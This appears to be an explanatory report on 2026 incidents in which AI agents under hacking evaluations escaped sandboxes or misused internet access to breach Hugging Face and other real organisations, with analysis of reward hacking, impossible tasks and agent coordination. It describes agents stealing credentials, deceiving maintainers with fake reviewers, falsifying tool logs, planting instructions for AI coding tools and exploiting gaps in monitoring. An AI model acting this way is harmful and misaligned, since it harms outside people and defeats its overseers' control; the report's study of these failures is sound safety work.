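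On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after it was broken into, which connected the two investigations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

### How many agents took part

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. METR, working with the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how to trick the benchmark's scorer. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

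A sandbox has to be much stronger when it holds this many agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. A single agent will almost certainly stay inside. But if 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. With a message board, the others can then follow its instructions. (The 1 in 10,000 is an invented figure, and real agents running the same model are not fully independent.)

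Several agents contributed to the intrusion. One found the tokens and the method for extracting Hugging Face's secrets, another reproduced the method and posted it, and a third ran the first command on a server. Agents also divided up the work. One that METR calls PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, and agents used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid disrupting each other. This did not always work, and some agents ignored requests to pause. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone.

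About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

Sol played a smaller part in the incident, but its involvement means the incident cannot be blamed entirely on an experimental model. OpenAI reports that one Sol agent repeated a break-in method and ran code on a different Hugging Face server before Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from going further. Other Sol agents read private data, and one copied some of it into a public dataset.

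Another unreleased model took part in the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. It belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training. Its agents found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access.

### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers, which are server processes that handle datasets. They gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services, private network and staff messaging platform. In one repository they proposed a code change and triggered an automated job, but the change never became part of Hugging Face's software.

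Some of the data belonged to Hugging Face's users. Agents downloaded a private 731-megabyte benchmark file from a user's account and copied rows from private datasets. They encrypted another private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products. Modal says its platform was not compromised, since the agents broke into only one customer's container. Agents also used a leaked login to store files at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1, and OpenAI found no effect beyond that account.

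The agents had more serious access to OpenAI's research systems. They gained administrator rights over a cluster and created connections that may have exposed part of it to the internet. They also replaced a trusted test program in the package server's cache with their own version, which could have taken over other test machines. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it.

These details come mainly from OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged as an adviser, helped validate OpenAI's key findings. METR did not investigate how far the agents got into either company's systems.

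### Failures of prevention, detection and response

Prevention failed because the other layers depended on the package server. On 9 July, the network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but they allowed the package server to connect. After the July outage, OpenAI fixed specific flaws but kept the same kind of server, with its internet connection and a cache that every agent could see.

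An operator cannot patch a zero-day in advance, but it can limit what an attacker can do with one. OpenAI emphasises that the agents used zero-days, but if the package server had held a fixed set of packages and had no internet connection, tricking it into fetching a web page would have achieved nothing. The agents also used methods that required no zero-day. They found working tokens on public pages, and on 19 July they broke out of a container using a published flaw in the Linux kernel for which an exploit was already available.

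OpenAI detected the agents' activity late. The alert that started its investigation came more than eleven days after the agents regained internet access, more than eight days after they first extracted Hugging Face's secrets, and six days after Hugging Face locked them out. The alert concerned their activity on OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI did not connect it to Hugging Face until the next day.

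*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) claims that OpenAI's current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because many agents described their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident and improving the monitors' ability to recognise this behaviour. It does not report how many false alarms the monitors would have raised.

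OpenAI staff noticed the early signals, but the response to them failed. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders on 27 June knew about the message board. Yet the leaders handling the 5 July outage did not know about the board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. They dealt with a compromised server and let the evaluations resume two days later. A better alarm would not have solved this problem, because staff already had the information.

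Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched after the restart. Stopping it would have helped only if someone had then investigated the message board and kept the evaluations closed. A response in May could have achieved more, because the research model was in training while agents had access to the board and the internet.

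OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. Its shorter post of the same day concedes more, saying they "should have". OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the signals. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for its lack of reflection on decision-making and safety culture. The criticism is fair on the June alert, because the report records the advice to continue but not the reasons for it.

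### OpenAI's repairs

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and cut off its research containers' outbound connections. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

OpenAI's longer-term plan, as it stood on 26 August, included some measures already in place and others still in development.

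- High-risk code must run inside virtual machines with two independent sets of network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these machines share.
- Chain-of-thought monitors must cover all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- OpenAI is setting rules for when staff must escalate a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
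- It is using its own models to attack its research systems and look for weaknesses.
- It is changing its training so that agents stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

The independent network limits address the dependence on a single server, and the escalation rules address the warnings that led to no action. The time limits are less reassuring. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour, and staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false before they must pause the activity, so agents could have up to an hour to act. On 11 July, the agents took 26 minutes to go from extracting Hugging Face's secrets to posting credentials on the board. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

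The company also paused some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its findings.

### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI allowed Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They could interview staff and request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

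The agreement covered seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July, including which models took part, how they collaborated and whether they tried to conceal their actions. It left out the incidents during training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's network, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its repairs. METR therefore did not assess why staff let the June run continue.

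OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It removed some details of how it trained and used the research model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, apart from any removals noted in the report.

The investigators nearly published with much less evidence. During their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI's later check suggested covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied a much larger set. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to the exact action that wrote them, and found a likely source for six more.

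In the larger set, METR also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a tool call to show a false command or result. All the cases METR found were small tests. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering with tool records it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two organisations may mean different logs, but neither report explains the difference.

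METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR's agents also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events, and Wijk called their analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR cannot rule out that its agents deliberately misled it.

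Some of METR's findings depend more on this analysis than others. The count of 70,000 messages and files comes from sorting the board's contents by format, which anyone with the data could repeat. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing. Accounts of why particular agents acted as they did are even less certain, because the investigators could not read most transcripts closely enough to check them.

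Soon after the disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date.

The Indian Express article objects that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack and allowed the researchers in for only a few days. The agreed period was in fact longer than a week, but nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later. In the same article, US congressman Suhas Subramanyam argues that companies should have to report such incidents, because nobody can tell how common they are while reporting is voluntary.

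METR received less access than it had earlier called for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's view that outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators could do neither for the research model.

METR defends the exercise as an excellent precedent, noting that OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation, answered their questions and twice extended their access. METR says nobody could have analysed so much material in six days without AI help. It acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

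The defence is convincing for the questions METR was allowed to study. METR's account of how the agents organised themselves is more detailed than OpenAI's and less flattering to the company. But METR did not examine the missed warnings or test the repairs, so the public has to rely largely on OpenAI for information about both.

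## Other tests in which agents acted against real people and organisations

OpenAI's agents exploited software flaws to get out of their sandbox. Agents in several other tests in 2026 also reached real systems, but through internet access they already had. AISI had granted this access on purpose. In tests that Irregular ran for AI developers, a misconfiguration had allowed it.

### AISI's test with open internet access

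On 25 July 2026, twelve days after Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents, AISI began comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It carried out 122 runs with seven models across the two ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines isolated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the agents could use the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

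By 28 July agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside the test in about a fifth of its runs. Most of its 17 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. Anthropic offers this model only by invitation, through Project Glasswing, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

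### The attack on an open-source project

The agent behind most of the actions had to break into the range and retrieve a protected piece of data. It searched GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, for words related to the exercise. It found an unrelated project and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the intended target may install.

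Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's outline of what happened over about a day and a half.

1. The agent opened a pull request that claimed to fix a crash but contained malicious code.
2. It emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and sent files through a transfer service. It also hid instructions in a bug report, aimed at any AI coding tool that might read it.
3. A suspicious user ran the malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment.
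4. Someone warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it.
5. The agent used a second fake account to pose as a reviewer who had checked the code and found nothing wrong.

The maintainer refused to accept the code. In its reasoning, the agent planned to post the fake review a few minutes after its own denial so that the review would look independent. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI had not told it to deceive anyone.

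Agents in separate runs also helped one another. One left public messages on GitHub inviting other agents on the same challenge to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents did so. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that another AI company's agent had left in public. It used the token to look for a way into the range and registered accounts with outside network services. It then exposed a server on its own machine to the internet, with attack code meant for software on the range, but the setup did not work. GitHub thus served the same purpose as the package server had at OpenAI, and it connected models from two competing companies.

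AISI has found no real-world harm from the agent's actions, although it acknowledges that some had limited effects. The good outcome depended on people who had not agreed to take part in the test. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses the case to argue that an agent is better judged by its methods than by the result. Nobody knows the result when they have to decide whether to stop the agent, and here it was harmless only because a person said no.

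### AISI's mistakes and changes

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. It responded much faster than OpenAI did, but it detected the agent partly by luck. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself, so an agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer.

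In a number of runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. The error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went outside that scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack, but it did not specify how they could use the internet or include an instruction not to try to manipulate people. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

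Willison considers the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had switched off the classifiers and put no limits on network access. This setup made the attacks possible, but five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action under the same conditions. Those five had only 44 runs between them, which is a small sample. AISI accepts part of the criticism. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.

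AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is giving its cyber ranges the fine-grained network controls it already used elsewhere, as well as monitors that can block an action during a run. It is also checking that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

The network controls are the most reliable of these measures, because they work even if nobody notices what an agent is doing. But agents still need to download tools, and OpenAI's package server shows that an attacker can misuse even a narrow route for downloads.

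The institute has also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, according to iTnews. In August it announced that METR would carry out an independent review. That review was still to come in November, when *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own study of the model, reported that the institute was sharing transcripts and access with METR.

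### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 hacking test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all six to tests that involved an environment run by Irregular.

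According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have access, and neither company had noticed. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

The worst damage occurred because Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into it. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the agent eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.

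In another run, Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions, which told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The agent published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register there, so it looked for a phone number it could use to sign up for an email account. It tried to raise money to pay for the number, then found a free email provider that worked.

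The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them. The package sent the company's credentials back to the agent, and the agent used them to get into more of the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

In the last breach, when an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. It stopped after finding that the application belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise.

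The earliest of these breaches dated from April, but Anthropic did not identify them until 24 July. By the time it published its findings on 30 July, it had managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Lemieux and Abouzeid count four such incidents in all, including one that Anthropic disclosed later.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate does not measure how often Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. Anthropic selected runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and it does not say how many had a working connection or how many contained a target that was hard to reach.

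Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to a failure of the test setup than of the model's training, since Claude was following instructions in what it had been told was a simulation. This is a reasonable defence of the early steps in each run. It is much weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the company was real. It is also weak for Mythos 5, which noted early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but later reasoned itself out of that correct conclusion. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5's conduct fell short whether or not the model believed it was in a simulation.

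The company also argues that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the attacks. If so, the breaches are stronger evidence of the risks of testing than of the risk from an ordinary customer's agent. But capability tests run without those safeguards, so the test environment has to block such attacks instead.

### Other developers' models

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models. As in the earlier incident, the models had been told they had no internet access, and the name of a fictional target matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic flaw in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. OpenAI reports no known effect beyond that site's data. Neither developer says whether the two real domains were the same.

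Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards and told OpenAI of related incidents in the same environment involving other developers. An outside evaluator can test models more independently than the company that sells them, but when several developers use the same evaluator, one mistake can affect them all. In principle, the environment is simple to check before a test begins. A program on the agent's machine can try to open an outside address, and the test should not go ahead if the program connects.

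Järviniemi and colleagues cite cases at two more companies. In August 2026 Meta published a statement on a misconfigured third-party hacking test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. The Information had reported that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. In September, according to NBC News, Google acknowledged that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

Agents have also probed real systems when their task did not involve hacking. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe findings by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, about agents that had to retrieve data from public sources. As early as March 2026, when ordinary retrieval failed, these agents looked for vulnerabilities in the data providers' systems, including government data services. The agents were in training or evaluation, not in use by customers. Agents in a hacking exercise can be defended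 on the grounds that they were told to attack something, but that defence does not apply here. These agents behaved more like the one at PocketOS, which met an obstacle in routine work and looked for a way round it.

### The same kind of attack in a simulation

After its July incident, AISI built a test of whether other models would attempt the same kind of supply-chain attack, this time with no connection to real systems. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*.

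1. A language model writes 100 scenarios, each with a difficult hacking challenge and a list of the networks that are in scope.
2. The agent starts with a summary of earlier work, in which every attempt has failed. Internet access appears to be on by accident.
3. The agent issues commands as usual, but no computer executes them. A second language model invents the results, including web pages and replies from maintainers.
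4. Graders record how far the agent goes, from researching an outsider, through building an attack, creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer, to delivering malicious code.

The first two stages have no effect outside the agent's own machine, so they are much less serious than the rest. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some agents ran out of time while trying to register a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

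Järviniemi and colleagues later used the test on eight models.

| Model | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

These results show that the July attack was not an isolated event. AISI told the scenario writer which situations were likely to bring out the behaviour, so the results don't predict how often a model would attack real people. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because the model filled its context window in 153 of its 200 runs.

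Anthropic had tentatively suggested that its more advanced models respond better when a target turns out to be real. Mythos 5 did far worse than Opus 4.8, so the table supports this only for models newer than Mythos 5. Even that later improvement is uncertain, because the newer Claude models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested.

A clearer instruction made Astra overstep far less often. AISI took the ten scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most often and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 4 of 49 runs with the sentence and in 26 of 50 without it. Anthropic had argued that a prompt with a clear scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Astra's result supports using such prompts, but an 8 per cent failure rate is far too high for an operator to rely on them alone.

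Astra also asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs in those ten scenarios, whereas the two older OpenAI models never asked. No person was there to answer, and the harness always returned the same automatic instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. The message is a common default in evaluation software. A safer default would refuse any request for wider access or end the run.

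A weakness of the simulation, which the real incidents do not share, is that Astra might behave differently if it believed the maintainers were real people. In 89 per cent of runs, Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Souly and colleagues reply that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise in either case, and that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

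OpenAI reached a different conclusion about the same model. In its system card, it reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on OpenAI's own alignment tests, which include a simulation of internal work with Codex. Both findings could be correct, since Astra may respect limits more often in ordinary coding and less often when it faces a nearly impossible hacking task with the classifiers off.

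### Escape, granted access and misconfiguration

Which precaution would have stopped the agents depends on how they reached the internet. Operators need stronger isolation to prevent escapes. Evaluators who grant internet access need to restrict it to what the task requires. To catch a misconfiguration, operators need to check the connection before the test.

| Test | Route to the internet | Who noticed | Consequence |
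|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Escape through a package server | Hugging Face detected the break-in, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | Access to Hugging Face's production systems, private code and user data |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Granted | AISI's general security monitoring | Deception of real people, but no harm found |
| Opus 4.7 at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Anthropic's review | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data |
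| Mythos 5 at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Anthropic's review | Malicious code on 15 systems and a breach at a security company |
| Anthropic's research model at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Anthropic's review | One company's application compromised |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Irregular | One website compromised |
| AISI's supply-chain simulation | None | Not applicable | None possible |

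The route the agents took is a poor guide to how much damage followed. The agents at Irregular broke into real companies without a zero-day, using weak passwords, exposed pages and other basic openings. AISI's agents had the widest access and, as far as AISI can tell, did the least harm, because the people they targeted were suspicious of unfamiliar code.

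## Why agents went beyond their assigned tasks

No operator had asked its agents to attack outsiders. OpenAI and AISI both conclude that the agents attacked them to complete their tests. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents. But similar incidents at other organisations suggest that the combination is less rare than OpenAI thinks, or that part of it is enough to cause such attacks.

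### A harmless case of reward hacking

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scorer rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the behavior in those attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI found an example of reward hacking in the training of the models involved in the July attack.

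1. An agent had to recreate a software library, a package of reusable code, without seeing the original.
2. It could send test inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with those of its own version.
3. It noticed a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the original.
4. It used the flaw to read the original code and copied it into its answer.
5. The scorer rewarded the copy.
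6. Training then made the behaviour behind the reward more likely, including the search for a flaw.

Nobody outside the exercise lost anything. But a model that earns rewards this way on many tasks may learn, more generally, to look for weaknesses in the test itself.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping sources of reward hacking. Sometimes the scoring rules reward behaviour that misses the purpose of the task, and the designers have to change what they reward. In other cases the scoring is reasonable but the environment contains a loophole that they have to close. The library task is mainly of the second kind, because an agent without access to the original could have earned the reward only by doing the work.

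Most of the cheating OpenAI found was milder, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A developer may want an agent to find shortcuts like these in ordinary work, which makes it hard to decide what training should discourage.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

Some of ExploitGym's 898 tasks may be impossible, and according to OpenAI no model has ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((93/198) ÷ (7/700)).

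METR describes how a task like this could lead an agent to the board. The agent fails to exploit the flaw and looks for another version of the software or for published instructions. Both are outside its sandbox, so it examines the package server, where it notices traces of other agents. The agent that founded the main board had concluded that the flaw could not reveal the flag because its target program discarded the faulty code's output, and it used its first message to ask for ideas.

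The 93 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of impossibility. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, so agents with solvable tasks had less time to find the board. An unsolved task may also be very hard rather than impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 without a correct answer. Both figures could be right, because an agent can sometimes capture the flag through a different flaw.

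Most agents with an unsolved task probably never joined the main board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents joined.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) later gave agents a task that was certainly impossible, because it was presented as part of ExploitGym but the program they had to exploit was missing. The agents hacked systems outside the scope of the task at very high rates, and some tried to break out of the sandbox, which the researchers had not meant to make possible. One of the models was GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, so this behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. However, the task included a file stating that the solutions were on Hugging Face, whereas the agents in July had to work out for themselves that the site might be useful.

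### Persistence and reasoning effort

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task and turned to forbidden methods more often as time went on. It had allowed them different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its customers can use, and participation in the message board rose with the amount allowed.

OpenAI set these amounts, so the pattern cannot be due to more rebellious agents choosing to think for longer. But it may be due more to agents having extra chances to find the board than to any change in the agents themselves. Suppose an agent has the same 0.1 per cent chance of finding the board at every step. About 10 per cent of agents will have found it after 100 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and 63 per cent after 1,000.

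AISI also lists persistence as one cause of its own incident. Persistence explains why an agent tries many approaches, but not why it fails to rule out the forbidden ones.

Long legitimate tasks require persistence, so developers cannot simply train it away. Limiting tests to a short time or few tokens would hide what a persistent attacker could do with the same model.

### Rewarded probing during training

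Another of OpenAI's training tasks shows how training can teach an agent to work around obstacles. The agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a simulated social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward.

OpenAI unintentionally set some impossible tasks in training, because tools fail and configurations contain mistakes in large-scale training. Agents probed their surroundings most often when a tool or internet connection was missing or broken. Training therefore sometimes rewarded agents for finding a way around the problem, when stopping to report it would have been better.

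To see how common this was, OpenAI had automated reviewers search the reasoning in millions of past attempts. Cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Forbidden probing also rose during one of the runs behind the research model that led the attack. These trends are consistent with models learning the behaviour from rewards, but more capable models also find more loopholes, which could explain part of the rise. The search also relied on knowledge of what to look for that was available only after the incident.

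An experiment at Anthropic gives stronger evidence that training can produce such behaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues took a model about the size of Claude Opus and trained it on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. They then placed the trained model, which they call Hacker-Opus, in simulations of the July incidents. It broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

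Hacker-Opus also tampered with its own scorer and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. When a test had no clear grader, or misconduct would not earn a reward, it appeared to behave well. Qi and colleagues found no sign of a tendency to preserve itself or sabotage research. They conclude that reward hacking in training is a "plausible risk factor" behind the real incidents.

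That wording is suitably cautious. The researchers chose the 80 tasks because they were vulnerable to cheating, to simulate training without Anthropic's usual precautions. Comparing the model with its earlier version also cannot separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effects of whatever else it learned in the same training, such as greater persistence.

### Instructions and incentives

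AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and there is good evidence that instructions make a difference. One sentence about scope restrained Astra in most runs of AISI's later simulation. OpenAI tested how often models compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness from its products. This result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed both together, it does not show how much the instructions alone contributed.

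Other instructions have had much less effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that inflated the score. The agents reward-hacked in 57.1 per cent of runs, and prompts that stressed valid results reduced this by only 6.2 percentage points. One possible reason is that these shortcuts affected nobody outside the task, whereas the instructions in the other tests concerned other people's systems.

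The agents in OpenAI's test were clearly told to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. An agent that believed its task was impossible expected to fail anyway, so the warning gave it little reason not to try other approaches.

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors make a similar point about the test's scoring. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report from Fortune, an agent that could not solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

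A simple calculation shows how a penalty would change the incentive. Suppose a pass earns 1 point, an honest failure earns 0, and a detected cheat loses c points. If a cheat succeeds with probability q, its average score is

q − c(1 − q)

which is better than an honest failure when q > c/(1 + c). Without a penalty (c = 0), any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point the chance must exceed 50 per cent, and with a penalty of 9 points it must exceed 90 per cent.

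An evaluation score does not retrain the model, so this incentive matters only if the model already tends to pursue high scores. A penalty could also encourage an agent to get better at hiding what it did. The penalty would work best in training, alongside a reward for correctly reporting that a task is broken.

### What contact between agents made possible

OpenAI trains its models to divide up work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes that this training also led agents to improvise their own communication channels. In some training tasks, an agent left notes in a shared place as a memory aid or to test a system, and other agents found the notes and realised that they were not alone. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

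In July, the message board let agents pass work to each other. The founder of the main board gave its notes to PHASEONE[big], a newcomer with the same task and a much larger token budget. PHASEONE[big] became one of the board's main coordinators.

The board also gave agents information that a lone agent could not get. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it normally never sees how the scorer works. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets arranged for scoring details to reach the others after submitting their own answers. At least half a dozen agents helped one of them, and its message revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

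Some of these experiments put an agent's own task at risk. For example, agents volunteered to disable their target programs to find out whether a modified copy would replace them. Other agents recruited volunteers and sometimes pressured them. METR describes one volunteer that still had a very large budget and hesitated to end its run early, but agreed after others urged it to.

Contact with other agents also affected what agents were willing to do. Many joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help with their own tasks, and some wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". Participation among agents on the board rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed that the first break-in method worked. Agents may have taken the others' conduct as a sign that the attack was acceptable, or just that it was likely to work.

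The effect of cooperation is hard to measure because nobody has rerun the incident without the board. METR found no case in which the agents achieved their main goal, a general way to fool the scorer, and it could not tell how much of their coordination was a distraction. Agents can also cause trouble alone, as the Mythos 5 agent behind most of AISI's incident did.

### Agents that refused

A few agents held back. One found the malicious datasets, judged that another agent was acting maliciously and decided not to get involved. Another had a stolen key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to on ethical grounds, but kept exploring the company's systems with other stolen credentials.

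A third agent found email credentials and asked the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent called 38148C vetoed this because it would manipulate a real person outside the sandbox, and the first agent complied. Yet 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face tokens and first extracted the company's secrets.

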